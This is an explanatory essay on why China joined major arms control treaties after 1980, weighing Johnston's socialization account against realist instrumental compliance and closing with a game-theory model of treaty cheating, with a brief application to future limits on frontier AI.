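# Socialization or Instrumental Compliance: Two Readings of China's Arms Control Record and What They Predict for Limits on Frontier AI

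## China's entry into arms control after 1980 and two explanations of it

Arms control is cooperation between states, including rivals, to limit weapons or their use, mostly through treaties but also through one-sided pledges and crisis hotlines. The People's Republic of China took part in almost none of it during its first three decades. Mao Zedong's government denounced the main nuclear agreements as ways for the United States and the Soviet Union to keep other countries weak. Between 1984 and 1997, Mao's successors joined the treaties on biological, nuclear and chemical weapons, and in 1996 they signed a ban on nuclear testing. Scholars disagree about why. Some hold that years of work inside international institutions changed what Chinese officials wanted. Others hold that Chinese leaders' goals stayed the same and that they joined once doing so required few sacrifices or had become useful.

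### The Mao-era position

China's quarrel with arms control began over nuclear testing. Mao ordered a full-scale effort to build the bomb in 1955, during a confrontation with Taiwan over two small islands that the United States had pledged to defend with nuclear weapons. In 1958, the three countries that already had the bomb, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, began to negotiate a halt to tests. Gallagher (2019) recounts in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* that Chinese leaders assumed a test ban that didn't limit the weapons themselves was meant mainly to keep China and France from becoming nuclear powers. They had little standing to object, since Taiwan held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971.

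The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain concluded the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow in July 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground tests legal. Within a week Beijing responded with its own plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes in *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*. Under the plan, all countries would renounce nuclear weapons and destroy them. As first steps they would close foreign military bases, set up nuclear-free zones (including one covering the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan), stop trade in nuclear weapons and the data for making them, and end all tests, including underground ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which China signed in 1996, is close to that last demand.

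On 16 October 1964 China exploded its first atomic bomb. *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, called the Moscow treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". It argued that the treaty left the United States free to make, stockpile and export nuclear weapons, and that the country had carried out several dozen underground tests since the treaty was concluded. A country that already had data from atmospheric tests gave up little by stopping them, while a newcomer that stopped might never get a working bomb. Chinese leaders presented their own weapon as a way to break the nuclear monopoly and bring abolition nearer. They also promised that China would never be the first to use nuclear weapons, which remains Chinese policy.

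The hostility extended to negotiations. In June 1966, as the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Limited Test Ban*, China said it would not join the test ban treaty "under any circumstance" or take part in any disarmament conference. An American ambassador had asked whether China would consider a mutual no-first-use agreement in connection with the treaty. The *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, also called that a fraud. Beijing's own 1964 proposal had gone further, asking the nuclear powers to pledge not to use nuclear weapons at all, either against countries without them or against each other. China also refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which would have recognized it as a nuclear-weapon state, arguing that the treaty's two classes of member discriminated against developing countries. Its conduct was milder than its language. According to Gallagher, China offered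 other developing countries peaceful nuclear cooperation but no help in acquiring weapons.

### Geneva, 1980

Beijing took over China's seat at the United Nations in 1971, which gave it access to the bodies where diplomats discuss disarmament. Deng Xiaoping, who led China from the late 1970s, judged a world war unlikely in the next 20 years and put economic growth first. Military spending fell from 4.6 percent of national product in 1978 to 2.1 percent in 1984.

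In December 1979 the Chinese government told the UN Secretary-General that it would take its place in the Committee on Disarmament in Geneva (called the Conference on Disarmament since 1984), where 40 states negotiated arms treaties by consensus. Zhang Wenjin, a vice foreign minister, gave China's first speech there on 5 February 1980, about six weeks after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan. The United Nations' *Final Record of the Fifty-Third Meeting* (1980) shows that China kept much of its old position. Zhang spent a good part of the speech attacking the Soviet Union, whose delegate interrupted twice, and told the committee to choose between "genuine" and "sham" disarmament. By his test, disarmament was genuine only if the two superpowers made drastic cuts first, and other nuclear states should join in only after that.

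This principle led Zhang to doubt most of the nuclear agenda. Zhang argued that a halt to the production of nuclear weapons would preserve the gap between large arsenals and small ones, and that a test ban alone would not shrink the superpowers' stocks. Zhang also considered it unfair to ask countries without nuclear weapons to give up the right to them while the superpowers kept building, but added that China did not encourage proliferation.

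Zhang took a different line on chemical weapons. He said China wanted an early convention that banned their use, manufacture and stockpiling, required states to destroy what they had, and provided for international inspection. He wanted the committee to draft it directly, without waiting for a few big powers to agree on a text. The speech is a useful baseline because Chinese policy on testing and non-proliferation reversed over the next 16 years, while the chemical weapons treaty that China joined contained the main terms Zhang had asked for on the first day.

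China held on longer to its demand that the superpowers disarm first. In 1982 it offered to stop testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons, and to join talks on reductions, if the superpowers also stopped and cut their arsenals by half. It later hardened this condition. By 1988, according to Gill and Medeiros in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, Chinese officials had replaced the figure of one half with "drastic" or "substantial" reductions, which let Beijing decide when the superpowers had cut enough.

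### The treaties China joined

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps. The first is *signature*, by which a government announces that it intends to join and must from then on avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The second is *ratification*, the formal consent that binds the state to every obligation once the treaty is in force. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body, decides on ratification. A state that joins late can complete both steps at once by *accession*. Most treaties enter into force when enough states have ratified them. The test ban treaty has a stricter rule that 44 named states must all ratify it, and China and the United States are among those that have not.

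*Compliance* means that a state's conduct matches its obligations. It does not show the state's motive, since a state that never wanted a weapon complies with a ban on it without effort. *Verification* means the inspections, data exchanges and monitoring that parties use to check that others keep a treaty. Gallagher reports a consensus among Chinese security experts that verification is an integral part of arms control treaties. Still, Chinese negotiators have worried that stronger countries would use inspections to spy.

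| Treaty | China's steps | What it forbids | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Acceded 1984 | Developing, producing, acquiring or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons | None: no inspectorate and no routine inspections |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Acceded 1992 | For the five recognized nuclear states, passing on nuclear weapons or helping others get them; for all other members, having them | International inspectors check civilian nuclear material in states without the bomb; no inspection of the five states' arsenals |
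| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Signed 1993, ratified 1997 | Developing, producing, stockpiling or using chemical weapons; members must destroy existing stocks | Declarations, routine inspections of military and industrial sites, and inspections at short notice on another member's demand |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) | Signed 1996, has not ratified | Any nuclear explosion, anywhere | A worldwide network of sensors already operates; on-site inspections must wait until the treaty is in force |

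The four treaties impose very different obligations on China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets it keep its nuclear weapons, and the Biological Weapons Convention gives other members no routine way to inspect its laboratories. Gill and Medeiros write that the nuclear agreements China signed earlier, including the treaties on Antarctica, the seabed and outer space, also placed no genuine limit on its arsenal or its deployment. They identify the test ban as the first time China agreed with many other states to cap its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions, and the ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention as the second. They also write that China had "lambasted for years" three treaties it signed in the 1990s, on non-proliferation, chemical weapons and testing. Zhang's speech supports this for non-proliferation and, more mildly, for testing, but not for chemical weapons.

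China also made smaller commitments. It joined the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, in 1984, and the Zangger Committee, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, in 1997. It made promises about missile exports in 1994 and 2000, though Gallagher notes that major questions remained about whether it kept them. China has not ratified the test ban, but there are still disputes about its nuclear testing. Japan Today reported that an American official accused China in February 2026 of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020.

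China's current position combines the accessions of the 1990s with the principle of 1980. In November 2025 the government published its first white paper on arms control in 20 years, the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). It endorses the test ban and further talks on a treaty to end production of nuclear material for weapons, as the Union of Concerned Scientists points out in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*. It again rules out cuts to the Chinese arsenal on the ground that those of Russia and the United States are vastly larger, a position consistent with Zhang's 1980 speech. A chapter on "leading" security governance in emerging fields is further from that speech, in which Zhang asked for a fair hearing and did not claim to lead.

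### Two explanations

Socialization is the process by which taking part in a group leads a state or its officials to adopt the group's norms. A norm is fully internalized when decision-makers follow it because they think it right or take it for granted, even when breaking it would benefit them. Johnston (2007), in *Social States*, studied socialization among Chinese diplomats in security institutions between 1980 and 2000, and distinguished three routes, ranging from copying procedures to a real change of mind. On this reading, a seat in Geneva obliged China to train specialists, who then spent their careers working with foreign diplomats and scientists. By 1997 the Foreign Ministry had a department for arms control. These officials came to see restraint as part of what a responsible major power does, and they argued for it at home. The case for this reading is strongest where a commitment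 limited China's material power. In 1996 China accepted a test ban despite the deep reservations of its own military scientists. The ban made it harder to modernize an arsenal far smaller than the American or Russian one, so a government concerned only with military power would have had good reason to refuse. Johnston concludes that growing social contact in these institutions helped lead Chinese officials to accept commitments that constrained China.

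Instrumental compliance means keeping a commitment because the expected benefits outweigh the drawbacks, with no change in what the state values. On this reading, Chinese leaders kept what the political scientist Christensen calls a "baseline realpolitik view of international politics" while their incentives changed. Growth after 1978 depended on foreign capital and technology, so a good reputation became economically valuable and sanctions became more damaging. The United States made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition for fully carrying out the nuclear cooperation agreement it had signed with China in 1985. Japan froze grant aid in 1995 over Chinese nuclear tests. China signed the test ban only after completing its last announced test in July 1996, and it has stayed out of every negotiation that would have reduced its nuclear forces. *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu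 2025) describes a Chinese arms control tradition that safeguards military modernization, ranks new capabilities above reassuring others and maintains a high level of secrecy. The instrumental reading therefore explains both the treaties China joined and the talks it refused, without requiring guesses about what officials privately believe. A good compliance record is not evidence against this reading, because states tend to join treaties they already intended to keep.

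Few specialists hold only one of these views. Gallagher writes that meetings of the International Atomic Energy Agency socialized Chinese nuclear industry leaders in the accepted practice of export control, but also that China dropped controversial nuclear deals when it stood to lose more from American sanctions than it would earn from the sale. Gallagher gives a third explanation for the breakthroughs, which is that Chinese leaders moved when they believed that the United States and other nuclear powers were beginning to accept Chinese ideas about security. By 2021, many in Washington held that two decades of engagement with China had failed, partly because it had not changed Chinese preferences about international norms and institutions. Johnston (2021) disputes that conclusion in *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*.

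The same disagreement now matters for artificial intelligence, because binding limits on frontier AI would achieve little without China. Such limits would be treaty obligations, with verification, that cap or prohibit the development of the most capable systems. If the socialization reading is right, habits formed in past treaties may carry over. China would send officials to the talks who find inspection normal and expect a major power to accept limits on dangerous technology, and some of that outlook might last even after the limits became burdensome. If the instrumental reading is right, little would carry over except diplomatic skill. Chinese leaders would judge each new treaty separately, and would weigh an AI limit by what they had to give up, what they got in return and how soon other countries would notice if China cheated.

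## How international institutions are said to have socialized China

The most detailed argument for the socialization reading comes from Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard University. Many scholars had noticed that states tend to adopt practices common in international institutions, but had said little about how ideas discussed in those institutions become government policy. In *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (2001), Johnston offered a theory of how this happens, and in *Social States* he applied it to China's participation in four security institutions.

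### The puzzle

Johnston writes in a chapter of Ikenberry and Mastanduno's *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (2003) that political scientists usually give one of two explanations when a state cooperates more after joining an institution. The first is that other members reward cooperation and punish its absence. The second is that membership strengthens one group at home against its rivals, so policy changes because different people control it. Neither explanation requires anyone to change their mind. Johnston argues that contact with other members can also change behavior without rewards, threats or a change in who is in charge.

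China was a hard case for Johnston because its leaders had long held a *realpolitik* outlook, in which states compete for security, one side's gain is another's loss, and a country can rely only on its own military strength for protection. A government that thinks this way should refuse limits on its relative power unless it is offered a material reward or forced to accept them. In Johnston's account, China accepted several such limits in the 1990s, and he could find no material reward or credible threat that explained them.

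China was also a newcomer, and research on socialization finds that newcomers, such as children, army recruits and immigrants, change the most. Johnston charted China's memberships and treaty accessions and concluded that it had joined international institutions faster, and from a lower starting point, than any other major power in the twentieth century. A senior Chinese analyst told him that before China joined its first regional security forum, it did not know its interests on many of the questions discussed there, because nobody had needed to research them.

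The case therefore allowed a test of where realpolitik thinking comes from. If it simply reflects a dangerous world, discussion should not weaken it while the world stays dangerous. If officials learned it, they might unlearn some of it in an institution based on different assumptions. Johnston looked for this effect in individuals and small groups, because diplomats and analysts attend the meetings, and he distinguished three mechanisms that could produce it.

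| Mechanism | What sets it off | Why officials go along | What evidence it should leave | Johnston's main case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicking | A newcomer does not know how to function in the institution | Copying the others is the quickest way to cope | New offices, procedures and vocabulary, with no change in aims | Conference on Disarmament |
| Social influence | A group whose opinion the state values praises or criticizes it | Praise brings status and criticism takes it away | Concessions under criticism, and officials who argue from the country's image | Amended landmine protocol |
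| Persuasion | Colleagues present new arguments and evidence | Officials come to believe the arguments | New reasoning at home as well as abroad, then new conduct, without payments or threats | ASEAN Regional Forum |

### Mimicking in Geneva

A delegation that joins a negotiation has to start work before it has decided what it wants. It must read drafts, answer technical questions and file working papers, in which states make proposals. China's delegates at the Conference on Disarmament learned these routines from other delegations. They also came to argue in technical terms, whereas Zhang Wenjin's 1980 speech had been mostly denunciation.

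In Johnston's account, the copying soon had effects in Beijing. As the talks became faster and more complicated, the Foreign Ministry needed specialists, who acquired knowledge that few others in the government had. That knowledge helped the ministry take the lead in coordinating arms control policy, in competition with the army and with the scientists and manufacturers responsible for the nuclear arsenal. By then, withdrawing from the negotiations would have hurt many officials professionally.

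Gill and Medeiros report that by the end of the 1990s the Foreign Ministry's arms control department had four divisions, covering nuclear matters, chemical and biological weapons, conventional arms and missiles, and research. The ministry created and enlarged the department while the government was shrinking the rest of the bureaucracy. The military built up expertise too. In 1998 its new General Armaments Department, which decided what weapons the forces bought, took over an arms control division staffed entirely by uniformed personnel. Gill and Medeiros also found that agencies bargained more openly than before and that officials were more willing to take advice from outsiders, including foreigners.

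The growth of this expert group is good evidence that China learned to negotiate, but weaker evidence that its aims changed, since a government with purely selfish aims needs experts just as much. Gill and Medeiros attribute the growth partly to China's need for people who could protect its interests as the agenda became more complex. Johnston himself, in the chapter for Ikenberry and Mastanduno, calls mimicking only loosely related to socialization. Mimicking matters indirectly, because officials who repeat a copied practice for years may come to take it for granted, and each act of cooperation sets a precedent that a government concerned with its image will hesitate to break. David Ambrosetti, a French political scientist who reviewed Johnston's book for *Critique Internationale* in 2010, wanted more on this point. He admired the history of the expert group but complained that it stops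 once Johnston has shown that the Chinese adopted the procedures.

### Social influence and the landmine protocol

In Johnston's theory, social influence works because a government values good standing for its own sake, but only among groups with which it identifies to some degree. The government still calculates gains and losses, but it counts praise and shame alongside money and weapons. Johnston used this mechanism to explain why China signed the nuclear test ban and accepted new rules on landmines, both in 1996.

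The rules on landmines and booby traps are in Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons considered especially cruel or indiscriminate. According to Mantilla's *Deflective Cooperation*, the convention has no means of verification or enforcement, and most observers think it failed to curb the use of these weapons. China gave up little when it joined in 1982. By the mid-1990s, mines left over from civil wars were killing and maiming thousands of civilians a year, and the parties met to tighten the protocol.

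The amended text, adopted in May 1996, set standards for the mines themselves. Every antipersonnel mine had to contain enough metal for a detector to find it. Mines scattered by aircraft or artillery had to destroy themselves after a fixed period, and deactivate if that failed. Soldiers could lay mines without these features only in marked and guarded areas. The protocol also prohibited the transfer of undetectable mines and extended the rules to civil wars.

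The new rules imposed real costs on the Chinese army. Landmine Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy*, a country profile by anti-mine campaigners, lists two state-owned companies that had produced at least 22 types of antipersonnel mine, six of them copies of Soviet designs. One of the best known, the plastic Type 72, contained almost no metal. The army would have to alter or discard old stock and pay more for new mines. As Johnston notes, it also earned money by selling mines abroad. The rules put part of that business at risk and gave the army nothing comparable in return.

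China's diplomats worried instead about international criticism. When China continued testing nuclear weapons between 1993 and 1996, developing countries had condemned it along with the West. Their criticism hurt more because Beijing presented China as a developing country. Mines did most of their damage in poor countries, so refusing to tighten the rules would have invited similar criticism. The International Committee of the Red Cross and a coalition of campaign groups were already demanding a complete ban, with support from a growing number of governments. Johnston found that it was the Chinese negotiators who looked for compromises. They wanted to avoid condemnation and maintain China's image as a "responsible" major power, while the army bore the expense.

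The compromise made the expense easier to bear by letting states postpone the rules on detection and self-destruction for up to nine years. China claimed the postponement when it ratified the amended protocol in 1998. It had also announced a moratorium in 1996 on trade in mines that did not meet the new standards, according to the website of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention. Between 1982 and 1998, China moved from a treaty that required little of it to one that made its army change its equipment, though slowly and without inspectors.

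In December 1997, more than 120 governments signed a separate treaty in Ottawa that banned the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of antipersonnel mines. China refused to join and still has not. Johnston treats this refusal, along with China's resistance to criticism of its human rights record, as a case in which social pressure failed, and he explains the failure by who applied it. Canada and its partners had negotiated the ban outside the established disarmament bodies, and campaign groups generated much of the pressure. Ambrosetti observes that such a process had little influence on governments used to negotiating with each other. The United States, Russia and India also stayed out.

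However, the two agreements differed in what they required of China's military as well as in their audience. The amended protocol let the Chinese army keep its mines if it improved them, while the Ottawa treaty would have taken away a cheap means of defending long land borders. *Do Wishes Matter?* (Varda and Popadić 2025) treats national security as the limit on what campaigners for a landmine norm could achieve. A realist can therefore explain both decisions by the military requirements alone. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, because the treaty that required more of China also had the weaker audience.

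China's later behavior toward the Ottawa treaty looks like an attempt to get credit for supporting the treaty without being bound by it. China told the members in 2018 that it accepted the treaty's principles and abided by its humanitarian aspects, and it voted for the United Nations resolutions on the ban in 2021 and 2022. Landmine Monitor reports that China sent observers from three government bodies to one of the treaty's meetings, the largest delegation from any state outside the treaty. A government indifferent to its reputation would be unlikely to do this. But China would have given up antipersonnel mines if its officials had come to think them wrong and felt bound by that belief.

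### Persuasion in the ASEAN Regional Forum

Persuasion is the most demanding mechanism, because it requires a change in what officials believe. Johnston's chapter for Ikenberry and Mastanduno draws on the finding in psychology that people change their minds partly by weighing evidence and partly by trusting whoever presents it. People are also reluctant to give up a view they have publicly committed to. Persuasion should therefore be most likely in a small group that meets often, where a newcomer has few fixed opinions on the subject and a good reason to think hard about it. It also helps if the officials' superiors are not watching closely.

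The ASEAN Regional Forum came close to this description. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) set it up in 1994 so that governments around the Pacific, including China, Japan and the United States, could discuss security. Its members, of which there were 22 when Johnston studied it, decided by consensus, so China could not be outvoted, and the forum could not pay or punish anyone. Its main idea was that states become safer by reassuring their neighbors, for example by explaining their military plans or inviting observers to exercises. China's diplomats had some freedom there because the forum was not central to Beijing's regional diplomacy and the army was not yet fully involved.

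Johnston said beforehand what would count as evidence of socialization. The officials' arguments for taking part should move toward the forum's own ideas, their conduct should then change in the same direction, and nobody should have paid or threatened them to make these changes.

The language Chinese officials and experts used about regional security changed between 1994 and 1997. Before 1994, Chinese writing, including papers for internal circulation, was skeptical of regional security bodies. Chinese analysts expected the United States or Japan to dominate any such body and preferred that China deal with its neighbors one at a time. At the first meeting of the ASEAN Regional Forum, China's foreign minister repeated the country's usual principles of sovereignty and non-interference. In November 1996 Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador who took part in the forum's unofficial meetings, used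 the term "common security" and called balance-of-power thinking dangerous. Two months later, at a training seminar in Canada, Chinese participants spoke of "mutual security", which one explained as meaning that a country is secure only if its neighbor is. By November 1997 "mutual security" had appeared in an official Chinese paper for the forum, and in December the foreign minister endorsed it.

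The new language had a concrete model in an agreement that China signed in April 1996 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, which limited military exercises near their borders and provided for observers. Much of it came from European Cold War agreements, and Chinese negotiators had at first needed the terms explained. Chinese specialists now presented it as an example for the rest of Asia, although earlier Chinese analyses had rejected European models for the region.

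In 1994 China objected to working groups that would meet between the forum's annual sessions. It accepted them in 1995, after some complaints about the name, and offered to co-chair one in 1996. In 1995 it also let the forum put the disputed islands of the South China Sea on the agenda, though it had long insisted on handling those disputes bilaterally. It did not block statements in 1995 and 1996 that indirectly criticized its nuclear tests. China at first opposed preventive diplomacy, which means outside help to stop a dispute from turning violent, but later negotiated warily over it and submitted its own paper on the subject in February 2000.

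The most striking evidence that Chinese diplomats felt some loyalty to the forum is anecdotal. A senior Canadian official told Johnston that Chinese delegates apparently left out of their reports to Beijing any suggestion that the forum might imitate Europe's Cold War security conference. That conference also dealt with human rights, so the comparison could have turned people at home against the forum. Other Canadian diplomats said that Chinese officials sometimes helped foreign governments word proposals so that Beijing would accept them. When the forum's group met in Beijing in 1997, with many Chinese officers present, the Chinese diplomats were stiffer and held to a proposal they had earlier hinted they might drop. Diplomats who behave this way are protecting the institution from their own government, at least in part, which is hard to explain if they only carry out fixed instructions.

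Johnston considered several other explanations. The forum could not reward or punish China, and the United States, which could have, was lukewarm about the forum. Some American officials thought China's talk of mutual security was a trick to lull other states or discredit American alliances in Asia. Johnston replied that if it were a trick, Chinese diplomats should have become more obstructive as the agenda grew more intrusive, but they became more relaxed. He also found that the people who talked most about mutual security were Foreign Ministry specialists and analysts fairly friendly to the United States. The fiercest critics of the American alliance with Japan were in the army, which had put forward proposals aimed at American forces before the phrase "mutual security" appeared.

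Johnston took a fourth explanation more seriously, which was that the diplomats may have learned that the forum was harmless without changing their aims. He answered that a committed realist would have grown more alarmed as the forum took up sensitive subjects, and that the officials who found its development reassuring knew that colleagues at home might disagree.

This reply leaves much room for doubt. The forum's measures were voluntary, with little monitoring and no penalties. China worked to keep preventive diplomacy from applying to Taiwan and its own territorial disputes, and it had a planned "conflict resolution" phase given a vaguer name. An official could have concluded, without any change in values, that participation still required very little of China. Ambrosetti also thinks Johnston struggles to rule out the realist alternative, in which Chinese leaders used the forum to resist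 American pressure. He adds that official speeches are poor evidence of what people believe.

Social influence can explain part of the same record. The forum's members agreed in August 1995 to encourage statements of defense policy, and China published a white paper on arms control about three months later. Gill and Medeiros attribute the paper largely to China's concern for its image among its neighbors, and note that the American defense secretary had been pressing for such a document since 1994. A favorable reception abroad encouraged a fuller paper in 1998. The sequence they describe, of pressure, concession and praise, could have happened without any Chinese official coming to value openness.

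### How far the evidence reaches

Much of Johnston's evidence consists of interviews, more than 120 of them according to Ambrosetti, with Chinese participants and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean officials who dealt with them. He combined these with counts of delegations, working papers and treaty accessions, and with a close reading of how Chinese vocabulary changed. The counts show that China took part more, but not why, so he depended on the interviews for motives. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, points out that the interviews were anonymous and dated from 1996 to 2001. Few Chinese officials would have discussed security policy under their own names, so he probably could not have interviewed them without offering anonymity. Some of the best stories come from Canadian diplomats, who had reason to see progress because Canada had promoted the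 forum's working groups and helped train Chinese officials in multilateral diplomacy.

Olson also objects that Johnston examines how others changed China but neglects how China may have changed them. Ambrosetti questions the theory's reliance on a distinction between status and power. A good reputation can help officials obtain money and authority at home, and powerful states can organize the disapproval that a theorist then counts as social pressure. If so, a concession made for the sake of a state's image may be partly a concession to power, and the landmine and test ban cases are less clearly examples of social influence.

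Ann Kent, an Australian scholar, covered more areas of policy in *Beyond Compliance* (2007), studying China's part in international bodies dealing with the economy, the environment and human rights as well as arms control. She distinguished compliance from cooperation, meaning a willingness to make some sacrifice to support an institution's purposes. She found that participation had improved China's record, but unevenly, and that China resisted most where outside scrutiny affected its sovereignty. Her findings support the idea that institutions matter beyond the few that Johnston chose, but also suggest that their effect is smallest where the leadership has most to lose.

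Johnston's group was small. The Foreign Ministry division that handled the Regional Forum had perhaps eight or ten overworked officers, and only a couple of them prepared its meetings. But he argued that a few people can matter if they change what others can respectably say. Before China could enter the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in 1980, its leaders had to revise the Leninist doctrine that war was inevitable, because opponents could otherwise have invoked Mao against joining. He thought talk of mutual security worked in a similar way, giving cooperative officials a legitimate argument and making it more embarrassing to act against the idea. Such talk could restrict even people who used it cynically.

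But diplomats do not make the final decisions in China. In 1998 the ministry's Asia Department commissioned a report from a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, partly to help it convince doubters elsewhere in the government, above all in the army, that the forum was worthwhile. Johnston conceded that he could not trace the ideas of the officials he studied through the rest of a very secretive process. His theory also holds that persuasion is most likely when leaders are paying little attention, as they do with matters they consider minor. Gallagher is more skeptical and denies that progress in arms control came from Chinese officials learning to think like their American counterparts.

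The study ends in 2000, and later events count against its more hopeful passages. Some of the officials Johnston followed believed that the forum had made China less likely to use force in the South China Sea, because China now had more diplomatic options. Chinese analysts at the time also admitted that the country had no workable military option there. From 2013 China built large artificial islands in the disputed waters and put military installations on them. In 2016 it rejected the ruling of a tribunal set up under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty whose rules it had promised the forum in 1995 to follow. Particular diplomats may still have changed their minds in the 1990s, but these actions suggest that their views had little influence on policy once China was strong enough to act differently. Johnston (2019), in *Failure of Engagement*, however, questions whether there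 was ever a single international order for China to accept or reject.

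## The realist case that China complies when it is cheap or useful

Johnston's argument for socialization depends on the claim that China accepted burdensome limits without being rewarded or threatened. Realists think that most of the treaties China joined required little of it, and that where a commitment required more, China either got something in return or feared a penalty for refusing.

### Depth and the selection problem

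By the mid-1990s a group of lawyers and political scientists had found that states keep most of their treaties even though other members rarely punish violations, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who supports cuts to music funding. She hears few wrong notes at concerts in her own district or in one that made no cuts, and decides that orchestras don't need so many rehearsals. But her own orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may keep their treaties because the treaties require little of them.

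Governments seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect its members to break, so most existing treaties are ones their members already intended to keep. Because of this selection problem, a simple count of violations cannot show whether a treaty changed anyone's behavior. Scholars have tried to correct for the problem statistically.

Downs and colleagues therefore asked how deep each treaty was, meaning how far it made a state depart from what it would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe what a state would have done, so they suggested two rough substitutes, the state's behavior when it signed and the direction in which that behavior was already moving. A treaty can be deep for one member and shallow for another, or deep in only some of its provisions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not limit China's arsenal, but it restricted China's nuclear exports, which in the early 1980s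 had included equipment sold without international inspection.

Downs and colleagues drew much of their evidence from American and Soviet arms control. The SALT I agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at about the number that each side already had or was building. SALT II, signed in 1979, required some cuts in launchers but left room for the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, when governments accepted stricter limits on trade protectionism in the early 1990s, they also made it much harder for an offender to block retaliation.

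Three arms treaties do not fit this argument well. The superpowers agreed in 1987 to eliminate their intermediate-range missiles, and in 1990 and 1991 to make large cuts in conventional forces in Europe and in long-range nuclear weapons. These agreements were deep, yet none had strong provisions for punishment. Downs and colleagues conceded this, but replied that the treaties may look deeper than they were because the Soviet political system that had built the weapons was disappearing. This reply defends their claim about enforcement but somewhat weakens realism more broadly, since it attributes the most ambitious arms control of the Cold War to a change in what one side wanted.

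### Ambiguity, weak capacity and deliberate cheating

Downs and colleagues were criticizing the view that compliance is a problem of management. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break treaties on purpose. Some violations arise because the text is ambiguous, others because a government cannot control the companies or officials the treaty regulates, and others because the promised changes take years. Chayes and Chayes expect compliance to be the normal case because governments lack the time and staff to keep reassessing whether each commitment is still worthwhile, and because bureaucracies tend to follow rules once they have them. Long negotiations can also change what officials consider the national interest, which brings this view close to Johnston's.

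Weak capacity explains part of China's early record. Gallagher writes that in the first years of economic reform the government had neither the knowledge nor the legal authority to control nuclear exports with both civilian and military uses. It had told its ministries, including the one responsible for the nuclear program, to set up trading companies and earn more of their own money. But Gallagher adds that the government lacked the motivation to control these sales, which weak capacity does not explain.

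A state can also use ambiguity in a treaty to shield questionable conduct. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 required the two superpowers to place certain early-warning radars on the edge of their territory. As Chayes and Chayes recount, the Soviet Union first built some as far as 400 kilometers from the border, which was arguably legal, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometers from the nearest border. Some observers thought the earlier American silence had encouraged this violation.

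Other cases are harder to explain innocently. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was the most ambitious arms control agreement of its time, and Downs and colleagues describe extensive cheating under it. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent heavier than announced, and two American aircraft carriers weighed close to 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. Both governments had the expertise to know what their ships weighed. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about or suspected.

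### When restraint pays

The naval treaty failed because violations stayed hidden and because discovery had few consequences. A simple version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how these two problems interact with depth. According to the political scientist Dai, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has dominated research on international institutions since the mid-1980s. Two states are better off if both show restraint than if neither does, but each would do best by cheating while the other shows restraint. Both cheat if they face the choice only once, but if they face it repeatedly, the prospect of losing the other's restraint may keep them honest.

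Suppose that a state values its situation in each period as follows:

- T is what it gets while it cheats undetected and the others keep the treaty.
- R is what it gets when everyone keeps the treaty.
- P is what it gets when there is no agreement.

T is larger than R, and R is larger than P. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the state values the next period compared with the present one. The detection lag L is the number of periods between the start of cheating and its discovery, after which the treaty collapses permanently.

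A state that always keeps the treaty gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. A state that cheats gets T for L periods and P in every period after that, which is worth

[T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L] / (1 − d).

Restraint pays if the first total is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P·d^L, and rearranging gives the condition

**d^L ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

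The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe any actual treaty. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. With a lag of six periods, d^L is about 0.53, and keeping the treaty is worth 30 while cheating is worth about 28.7. With a lag of seven periods, d^L falls to about 0.48, and cheating is worth about 30.9. The state therefore switches from complying to cheating because it can conceal a violation for one more period, even though its values and the treaty's terms have not changed.

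A deeper treaty affects the condition mostly by raising T, because a state that has given up more usually has more to gain by secretly keeping it. Downs and colleagues found this in a model of two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without a treaty. Two periods of punishment were enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even permanent punishment could not support a cut of more than about 37 percent. If a treaty bans something a state doesn't want, T is no larger than R and the state complies however long the lag.

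Sanctions work by lowering P, the cheater's payoff after discovery. If a lasting penalty cuts it from 1 to 0, the state in the example will show restraint even when cheating takes up to eight periods to discover. Loss of status also lowers P, so Johnston's social influence fits the model too, at least where the shame depends on being caught.

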